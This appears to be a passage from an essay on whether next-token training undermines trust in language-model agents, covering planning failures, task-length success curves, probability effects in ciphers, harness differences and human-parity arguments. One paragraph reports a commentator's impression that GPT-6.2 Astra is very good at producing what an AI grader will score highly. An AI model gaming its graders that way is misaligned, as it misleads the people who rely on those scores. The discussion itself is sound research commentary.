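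In next-token training, the model predicts each stop from the correct earlier stops, which the training text supplies. Given the first stop, it can find each later one by looking for the connection that starts at the previous stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The shortcut works for every stop except the first, so once the model has learned it, only the first stop can teach it to trace the road back. When the model has to produce a route by itself, it isn't given the first stop, and with five roads a guess is right one time in five.

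Both a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and Mamba, a network with a different design, failed the task on new maps of the same kind as those in their training. Training a model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the earlier tokens among them, solved the problem in some settings. This supports the training argument better than compounding does, because the failure comes from next-token training itself.

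Writing ordinary text sometimes requires similar planning. A Python file usually begins by naming the libraries it uses, so writing the first lines well requires some idea of the code that will follow. When a model trains on such a file, the library names help it predict the code, but it gets less help learning which libraries to name. Yet the experiments on rhyme found some planning even in base models, so the failure on maps doesn't extend to every task that needs foresight. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that next-token training can fail to teach planning, but they leave open how often this happens.

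An agent can sometimes make up for a missing plan by trial and error. If it could travel along the roads, it could follow one to the end, see that it was in the wrong place and return. This takes at most five attempts with five roads, but if the agent faces ten such choices in a row, with no sign of success until the end, there are nearly ten million routes. Trial and error also fails if the first wrong turn does harm that can't be undone. Reinforcement learning on complete attempts may help, because the model then has to choose the first stop itself, without being given the rest of the route.

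Predicting well is also different from choosing well when an agent learns about its surroundings. Some developers train agents to predict what they will observe after each action. Cai, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, 2026) compared this with a method in which the agent lists what it believes and what it needs to know before acting, then trains on answers drawn from records of earlier actions. They tested both methods on a text game about household tasks and a simulated online shop. All the models in the paper's table had 1.5 billion weights and the same later training.

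| Extra training | Success at household tasks | Success at shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Predicting the next observation | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Answering what the agent needs to know | 83.1% | 73.4% |

Predicting observations helped, though less than training on the information a decision needed. So a prediction objective doesn't prevent a model from learning to act. A larger model wrote the answers for the third method, while the second method used the game's raw text for the household tasks, so the larger model may explain some of the difference on those tasks.

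### Reporting a wall and walking into it

Even an agent that has the necessary information may not act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. The model saw a nine-by-nine text map with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step it reasoned and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The analysis covered 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

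They used probes to estimate how the model's internal activity represented its location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it seemed to value each situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from these estimates. A gap of zero means that the model chose the best move according to its estimated beliefs and values.

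The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose without reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The moves fitted the estimated position better after reasoning, even though that estimate had become less precise. The probes placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning, but only 60.8% of the time afterwards.

Okcu and colleagues also examined three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When they asked it separately whether the direction it had chosen was blocked, it correctly said yes in all three cases. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent that describes a situation correctly will act correctly in it.

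Three hand-picked cases don't show how common this is. The question may also have led the model to work out something it hadn't used when it chose the move. In situations not used to fit them, the inferred values predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, so some of the gap may reflect error in the estimates rather than a failure to act on information. The model also received no record of its earlier moves, so after hitting a wall it saw the same map again with no sign that it had just tried that direction. An agent whose input includes the result of each action has a better chance of correcting itself.

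The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. The researchers cut the reasoning short at various points, measured which move the model preferred, and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always changed its preference. When that probability was at least 0.95, the sentence still did so 62.5% of the time. A false sentence in an agent's reasoning can therefore cause a wrong action in the next step.

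### How success falls with task length

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, though the reason is harder to establish. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in METR's 2025 data, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take a skilled person less than about four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

More recent models can do much longer tasks, but their success rate still declines on tasks well short of the usual headline figure, the length at which they succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the task lengths at which METR's fitted curves reach 50% and 80% success. The last column shows what the 80% length would be if an agent failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, which is about a third of the 50% length (log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32).

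| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 80% success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit.

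All three curves start to fall earlier than a constant failure rate would imply, and then fall more gently. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that agents fail at a constant rate, so that each has a half-life like a radioactive substance. In 2026 he concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. If so, an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second, which is the opposite of what people who worry about compounding errors would expect.

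Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support Ord's new conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. The agent seems less likely to fail with each successive hour, although the failure rate within each task is constant. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 support the idea of a mixture, since the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length.

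Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If an agent tends to succeed on the same tasks, two runs of a task will both succeed more often than if all tasks of that length were equally hard. Zhao compared that frequency with the success rate of single runs to estimate how the failure rate changes over the course of a task, and found no evidence that it falls. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest that it rises, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times.

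These results depend on assumptions that the data can't test. One is that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Even a rising rate could be explained either by errors building up within a task or by tasks that take people twice as long being more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

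Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did something close to this with nine models, all old or small by the standards of late 2026. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each tool call revealed the next link. The chain's length could vary while the kind of step stayed the same.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
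| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Across this and three other tasks, a constant chance of success per step fit best of the simple curves Mittal tried in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. DeepSeek-V3's results on the hidden chain, though, decline faster than that. Its 67% over eight steps corresponds to about 95% per step, which would give 82% over four steps and 45% over sixteen, but it scored 100% and 27%. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from an error. That lack of recovery is why the agents here behaved much as the compounding argument predicts. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever that takes little effort. Qwen2.5 7B oddly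 improved between four and sixteen steps, so single figures in the table may be unreliable.

Long inputs don't seem to be the main reason success falls as steps are added. In the other three tasks, Mittal gave some agents a shortened history with a summary of the current state, and their success fell faster than it did for agents with the full history. Products such as Codex also replace a long input with a shorter version, so they could have the same problem, although a recent model may write a better summary than the one in this experiment.

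Somewhat newer models also failed more often as researchers lengthened tasks in a simulated physical environment. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), success rates at four increasing task lengths were 93%, 41%, 26% and 7% for GPT-5 variants, and 96%, 26%, 11% and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The most recent figures come from work inside OpenAI and Google, which published the data in the autumn of 2026. Naam analysed it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At OpenAI, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they did so on tasks of about nine minutes. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded 80% of the time on METR's tasks of about four hours.

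Part of this difference comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At that ratio, a four-hour METR task would take such an expert 24 minutes, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But newer models should have done better than Mythos Preview, and Naam calculates that projections from METR's data to current models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

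Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent that breaks something in such a test can often try again, so its score can include tasks it completed only after recovering from a mistake. The same agent may do worse with a live customer database, where the first wrong command can delete records that nobody has backed up.

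## What differences in performance between tasks show

An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length, and it can vary between tasks that look equally easy. In an extreme case given by Ku and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29. Many people attribute such failures to next-token training, and there is good evidence that they are right about some of them. But the same training also contributes to the model's successes, so it can't by itself explain why the model succeeds at one task and fails at another.

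### A prediction from the training objective

The evidence comes mainly from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are traces of it that appear when people use a model for other tasks.

McCoy and colleagues predict a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Features that developed for one purpose can also work poorly for another. The human body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which may help explain why so many people have back pain.

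"Embers of Autoregression" makes three predictions about language models. Models should do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on equally complex tasks that are rare, because they have had more training on the common ones. They should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks with only one right answer. Likely inputs should also help, but less, since they matter only when a task depends on something the model learned about that particular input.

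The second prediction is the least obvious, and McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' theorem. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to a product:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

P(input | output) expresses how well a candidate answer fits the input, and P(output) how common that answer is as text. In one of McCoy and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 had to decode messages in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose the model has an imperfect grasp of the cipher, so that "Annathon" fits the coded letters only 50 times better than "Annabeth". If "Annabeth" is 1,000 times more common in text, it comes out ahead by 20 to 1. With a perfect grasp, "Annabeth" would not fit at all, so it wouldn't matter how common it was.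 McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it calculated these two quantities, not that it does calculate them.

"Embers of Autoregression" tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Most have a simple procedure that works equally well whatever the words are. For example, a person who can decode one message can decode others in the same code. To vary how likely the answer is, the paper uses three versions of 100 sentences from a news site. The first is the original, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The second replaces some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The third shuffles the words of the second, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

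These are some of the results for GPT-4. Pig Latin is a children's game in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray".

| Task | What differed | Accuracy with the likelier text or task | Accuracy with the less likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the 13-letter cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The usual rules or a rare variant | 42% | 23% |
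| Encoding in the 13-letter cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

The models did better on common tasks than on rare ones that were equally complex. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is about 60 times more common on the internet than one that shifts by two, because people use it to hide spoilers, and both models decoded it much more accurately. GPT-4 could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

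McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. They asked for answers directly, although they knew that asking a model to work step by step can greatly raise its accuracy. The comparison between tasks is still fair, because they asked in the same way for each. But the percentages are a poor guide to GPT-4's best performance, and a worse guide to the performance of an agent that reasons and runs programs.

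They also analysed only next-token training and left later stages for future work, reasoning that pretraining takes up much more of the training. That was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but it is harder to justify for models that have had extensive reinforcement learning.

### Fluent errors and improbable successes

Some of GPT-4's errors are the kind the training argument predicts. Asked to decode a message in which each letter was shifted 12 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4's sentence reads well, and a user could not tell from it alone that it is wrong.

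The same experiments also count against the strong reading of premise 4, that an agent's outputs are plausible but don't depend on the facts. In the hardest version of the reversal task, the right answer was a nonsensical string of words. A system that produced only plausible text would have rearranged those words into something more sensible, but GPT-4 gave the exact string 53% of the time. That is hard to explain unless its output depended on the input even when more likely text was available. The dependence was unreliable, though, and it weakened when the right answer was less likely, as the training objective predicts.

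### Reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study on this preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance in all four tasks used to test it. In decoding ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely, where it did almost as well as GPT-4 had done on ordinary sentences.

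How common the task was mattered much less. Earlier models were far worse at forming acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, whereas o1 scored 99.9% and 100%. Such high scores could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting it into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded a 13-letter shift better than a 12-letter shift, but only when the hidden sentence was unlikely.

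OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden but disclosed its length. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same. In other tasks, rare and common variants took about the same number of tokens. So a task can be harder for a model without causing more errors, in which case the user waits longer and pays more.

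McCoy and colleagues suggest two sources for the remaining effect. The model generates its reasoning token by token, so it may favour likely text there too. And if it weighs several lines of reasoning against each other, it may favour one that leads to a likely-looking answer. They propose adding components that don't use probabilities, such as a program that runs Python code. Agents now have such tools and can write a few lines of code to shift the letters, which works equally well whether or not the message makes sense. The model could still enter the wrong shift or miscopy the result, but it no longer has to decode the message itself.

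Nobody seems to have published a replication of either study on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known how much of the effect remains in them. The nearest recent experiment is *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), which tested whether models follow a database when its contents contradict what they learned in training. When a question required reading a single cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with the original and altered databases. On questions that needed longer reasoning across tables, its accuracy fell from 77% with the original databases to 58% with the altered ones. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 95% to 89% on the same questions. Both are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. But the pattern resembles the one in ciphers, where familiar content also interferes most when the task is hard enough for the model to be unsure.

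How developers teach a model to reason also seems to matter. *OpenThoughts* (2025) gave models several versions of a simple word problem with the same structure but different surface details. Small models trained to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones did well on some versions and badly on others. The results of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

### One objective and many success rates

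Grzankowski, Downes and Forber imagine two models, one good on baseball and the other on baking. Next-token training can't explain this difference, because both models had it. Nor can the training objective explain why a single model does better on some subjects than others, since it was the same for every page of the model's training text.

*Embers of Autoregression* uses more than the next-token objective to predict differences in accuracy, so it is not a counterexample. McCoy and colleagues list three things that define the problem a model has to solve: the training task, the training text, and the kind of network. A 13-letter shift is common in the training text, and a 2-letter shift is rare. With different text, the same objective would have led to different predictions. In the baseball case too, the most likely explanation is the text each model was trained on, or what its developers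 later rewarded.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that next-token training is consistent with every outcome. Their objection is therefore correct about the training objective alone. But when combined with facts about how often certain text occurs, the objective yields predictions about particular tasks that could turn out to be false.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the claim that models only predict tokens to the view that evolution acts only on genes. Organisms pass on their traits by copying genes, but some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves while damaging the genome they belong to, and biologists can't understand such cases without considering both the gene and the genome. Similarly, a model produces a paragraph one token at a time, but whether the paragraph is a good answer depends on how the tokens relate to each other, which a description of that process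 leaves out.

### Proofs and research proposals

The contrasts have become sharper as models have improved. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The average budget was three hours of computing per problem, according to *AI #189*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it was produced via Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a plausible proof with one invalid step would have failed the check.

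Models do much worse at judging research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt confident. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

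The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on agent benchmarks, scored close to chance. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the differences between models mean little. The average also combines two kinds of pair. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A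 model that does this could score below chance on those pairs and still be useful for judging others.

The answers in this test are also human preferences, which are less certain than a proof. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test may therefore account for some of the gap between 60% and 77%, but probably not all of it.

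Agents already do some safety research in which success is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that search the literature, propose a way to reduce one kind of misbehaviour in a small model, and test it by training the model for about half an hour. They repeat this many times, and a benchmark measures whether each fix works. Anthropic considers such work comparatively safe to automate because it doesn't depend on a human judge, who could miss errors.

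One explanation for these contrasts is that models do best on tasks where a program can check the result, because developers can then train them by reinforcement learning on a very large number of attempts. An agent can also check its own work on these tasks as it goes. This would fit Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly. He is reporting his impression from using the model, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of checkable rewards. But if the explanation is right, the most important differences between tasks in 2026 come from post-training, which premise 1 of the training argument leaves out.

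### The same weights in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the foundation's standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives its scores as 62.7% and 99.9%. R&D World explains that OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. In a long game, a model without that record may have to work out the rules again from what it can see. With the adapter and at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

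Both runs used the same weights, produced by the same training. The higher score shows that the model could learn new rules in these games, since a program that stores text can't solve them by itself. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model lacked this ability and blamed next-token training.

The Next Web's title, however, exaggerates in the other direction. Models improved from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard setup in about eight months, without the adapter. Both figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are correct, and which one matters depends on how someone plans to use the model. A developer whose harness discards the reasoning after each call should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

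### From a failed variant to a missing ability

People often infer from a failure on a variant of a task that a model lacks the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this to a tutor whose student does well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on those of other teachers. The tutor begins to suspect that she has reused her questions and that the student has memorised the answers. Applied to models, the inference has three steps:

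1. If a model has a certain ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails at one of them.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and people should be less confident that the model has it.

A popular example is the riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash, and whose surgeon then says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. One user concluded that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) concludes more cautiously that failures on rare task formats and uncommon inputs suggest that memorisation significantly influences what models do.

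The inference lowers confidence without settling the matter, and by how much depends on how often a model with the ability would fail anyway. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model has a general method for a task. A model with the method would fail a given variant 10% of the time, and a model without it 70% of the time. After one failure, the probability that it has the method falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.7}\approx 36\%$$

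A second failure on an unrelated variant would lower it to about 8%. But if both failures had the same outside cause, such as a confusing format, the second would lower it only a little.

In linguistics, competence is what a speaker knows, such as the rules of grammar, and performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired speaker can make a grammatical error without having forgotten the rule. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that models can also fail at a task without lacking the ability, for instance because the task makes an extra demand or another process inside the model interferes. People also fail predictably on certain kinds of question, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

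This defence supports claims about a model's abilities better than it supports trusting the model, because reliability depends on performance. If an agent understands delivery rules perfectly but writes the wrong symbol in one file out of five, the shop still overcharges its customers. The distinction between ability and performance helps a developer mainly by suggesting a remedy. If the model has the ability, a clearer instruction, more reasoning or a different harness may bring it out, as OpenAI's adapter did on ARC-AGI-3. Otherwise, the developer needs another model or a person to do the task.

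### Letter counting and tokens

Earlier models often failed to count the r's in "strawberry", and many people cited this as proof that the models couldn't reason. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues attribute the failure to how a model receives its input. It may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number that doesn't show which letters the token contains. They compare this to a limit on perception.

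Tokens are only part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues expected this objection to their experiments, many of which involve single letters, so they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 one-token words. The models spelled 99.8% and 99.9% of them correctly. The information about the letters was therefore in the weights, even though it wasn't in the input, and the models failed to use it when they had to answer at once. Tokens also don't obviously explain why a list of 30 letters is so much easier to count than a list of 29, but the frequency of the two numbers in ordinary text does.

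More recent models have largely overcome the problem. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) gave six models five letter-counting questions, 100 times each. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a high level of reasoning. Two of the six, both Claude models, answered every question correctly in both conditions. These models were also pretrained to predict the next token, so the earlier failures on "strawberry" did not show that such training makes counting letters impossible.

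### Questions that a model has seen before

A model's success on a test can be misleading, just as its failure can. The model may have seen the test and its answers in its training text, which researchers call contamination. Developers rarely publish that text, so outsiders can seldom check. The best protection is to write new questions for the test.

It is less clear how new the test questions have to be. Psychologists use stories like that of Sally and Anne to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. A story with only the names changed is new, but a model that had memorised the original could still answer correctly. A story with different objects, places and false beliefs is a better test, though with enough changes it may start to measure something else. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues note that people's results also depend a lot on practice and on how a question is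 put, so a model shouldn't have to be free of such effects to count as having an ability.

*Embers of Autoregression* compares a model's performance on a common version of a task with its performance on a rare version that is no more complex. The gap in performance gives a rough idea of how much the model's success depends on familiarity. For GPT-4 on Pig Latin, the gap was 19 percentage points.

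Memorised answers could explain a high score on a published exam, but not these results on open problems in mathematics, because nobody had written down the answers to those problems. The training text may well have contained many of the ideas that the proofs combine, but the same is true of what human mathematicians read.

### How finely to define an ability

Whether a failure counts against an ability also depends on what the ability includes. GPT-4's trouble with a 12-letter shift counts against an ability to decode letter shifts in general, but not against an ability to decode the 13-letter shift, which is a different task. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this the specificity problem and doubt that the data alone can solve it.

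How well models perform on "research taste" can depend on how it is defined. TASTE measures agreement with researchers about which proposals are better, and the leading models barely beat chance. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) counts choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results as parts of research taste, and measures the last two. A model receives a fixed research problem and repeatedly decides which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent carries them out. The coding agent is the same for every model, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the scores.

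The score is based on how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. Sherburn estimates that the experts used 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. A writer could therefore cite one careful study from the second half of 2026 to claim that AI has better research taste than experts, and another to claim that it has almost none.

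Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared proposals by models with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. This suggests that designing a study and choosing what to study are separate abilities, at least in current models, and that using one word for both will mislead people about one of them.

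The choice of measure affects trends too. Sherburn scores the same runs in two ways. The leading models' scores for how much computing they save have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their scores for the quality of their final results double every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### Predictions for a class of tasks

Data on tasks support claims about how often a particular system succeeds on similar tasks under the same conditions. Even a class of tasks that looks narrow may be too broad for a single success rate. GPT-4 decoded the 13-letter cipher correctly 51% of the time for ordinary sentences and 13% of the time for scrambled ones. It would be right about 47% of the time for someone whose messages were 90% ordinary sentences and 10% scrambled ones, but only 32% of the time if half were scrambled. Any single number for how well GPT-4 decodes ciphers therefore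 depends on the mix of messages it receives. A single number for how far to trust language models would have to average over baseball, proofs, research proposals and everything else people ask of them.

The embers studies give a reason to separate tasks where the right output is common from tasks where it's rare. Suppose an online shop always rounds fractions of a cent down in the customer's favour, while most code rounds to the nearest cent. An agent that rewrites the checkout page might round to the nearest cent, and a reviewer could easily miss the error because the code would look normal. A developer who knows about the effect of output probability can add a test with a price for which the two kinds of rounding give different totals. This example extends a 2023 finding about ciphers to software in 2026, and nobody has shown that current agents make this mistake more often than other mistakes.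 But the test takes a minute to write, and its result will be better evidence of whether the agent's code rounds correctly than the cipher finding is.

Performance on one class of tasks is evidence about another only if the two are alike in the ways that affect success. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-chance score on research proposals is no reason to doubt a proof that Lean has checked. The proofs of 2026 also don't justify letting a model decide which research a laboratory should fund.

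## Whether the argument would also discredit human thinking

According to the parity objection, if the training argument discredited language models, it would discredit people too. Human brains also came from a process that didn't aim at truth. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and have children. According to one theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by predicting what the senses will detect next. Yet nobody dismisses a doctor's diagnosis as merely plausible because of how brains evolved or how they learn.

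### Levels of optimization

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes this objection on his blog. He thinks that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse how it learned with what it learned. He compares people and models at several levels:

| Level | In people | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the learning method | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
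| Learning | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| Result of learning | Knowledge of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also knowledge of the world, and methods for using it |
| Low-level machinery | Doughnut-shaped patterns of brain activity that track location | Spiral curves that track the number of characters in a line |

A student working on a maths problem isn't thinking about having children, although her brain evolved because it helped her ancestors have them. She doesn't feel that she is predicting anything, either. She learned to add partly because adding was the only way to predict what her teacher would say after "three plus three is" (Alexander admits that this is an oversimplification), but now she just adds. Similarly, a monk can take a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

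This is a good reply to premise 2, that we can tell what a system does from what its developers trained it for. But Alexander acknowledges that the comparison with reproduction is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the companies' pursuit of profit rather than to next-token training. The comparison with sensory prediction is closer, but it depends on a disputed theory of the brain. He also leaves hallucinations, and the differences between tokens and sensory input, for a later essay. He is arguing against the claim that only humans really think, which is a separate question from whether to trust language models.

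### The critic's choice

A critic who distrusts language models because of their next-token training can either accept that human conclusions are merely plausible too, or name a relevant difference between humans and models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues give the same kind of choice to people who try to debunk the claim that models have minds.

Accepting the conclusion for humans is less absurd than it sounds. When a mistake would be expensive, people already follow something like premise 6, that nobody should trust an output without an independent check. Software companies ask a second programmer to review changes, and some banks require two signatures on a large payment. But people can't follow the premise everywhere, because someone has to read and understand the result of each check, and that person's interpretation would then need its own check.

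The parity objection shows that the whole reason for trusting people more than language models can't be that the models didn't originate in a search for truth. It doesn't show that anyone should trust the models, since a consistent person could respond by trusting people less.

### Plantinga on evolution and reliable minds

Philosophers debated whether evolution undermines human thinking long before language models existed. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Alvin Plantinga argues that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He doesn't object to evolution itself, since God could have guided it to produce reliable minds. Without such guidance, he argues, natural selection affects beliefs only through the behaviour they cause.

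False beliefs can cause useful behaviour. Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric man who runs away from a tiger. Paul may want to live and believe that the tiger is dangerous. Or he may want to pet the tiger, and believe that it is a friendly cat and that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. Both sets of beliefs and desires save his life.

Plantinga also doubts that the content of a belief would affect behaviour if people were purely physical. He argues that the nerve cells that make up the belief would move the muscles in the same way whatever the belief was about. This resembles the claim that token probabilities fully explain an agent's report, and that the test result therefore explains none of it.

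Let R mean that human faculties are reliable, N&E that naturalism and evolution are both true, and C that the content of beliefs affects behaviour. Then

$$P(R\mid N\&E)=P(R\mid N\&E\&C)\,P(C\mid N\&E)+P(R\mid N\&E\&\text{not }C)\,P(\text{not }C\mid N\&E)$$

Plantinga's rough estimates give 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. He concludes that the probability is either below one half or impossible to estimate, and that either way a person who accepts N&E has a reason to doubt all their beliefs, including N&E.

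Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that selection can act only on traits that some ancestor had. Zebras run from lions rather than shoot at them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Likewise, Plantinga can imagine a system of false beliefs that would have kept Paul alive, but he also needs a reason to think that such systems were available to evolution.

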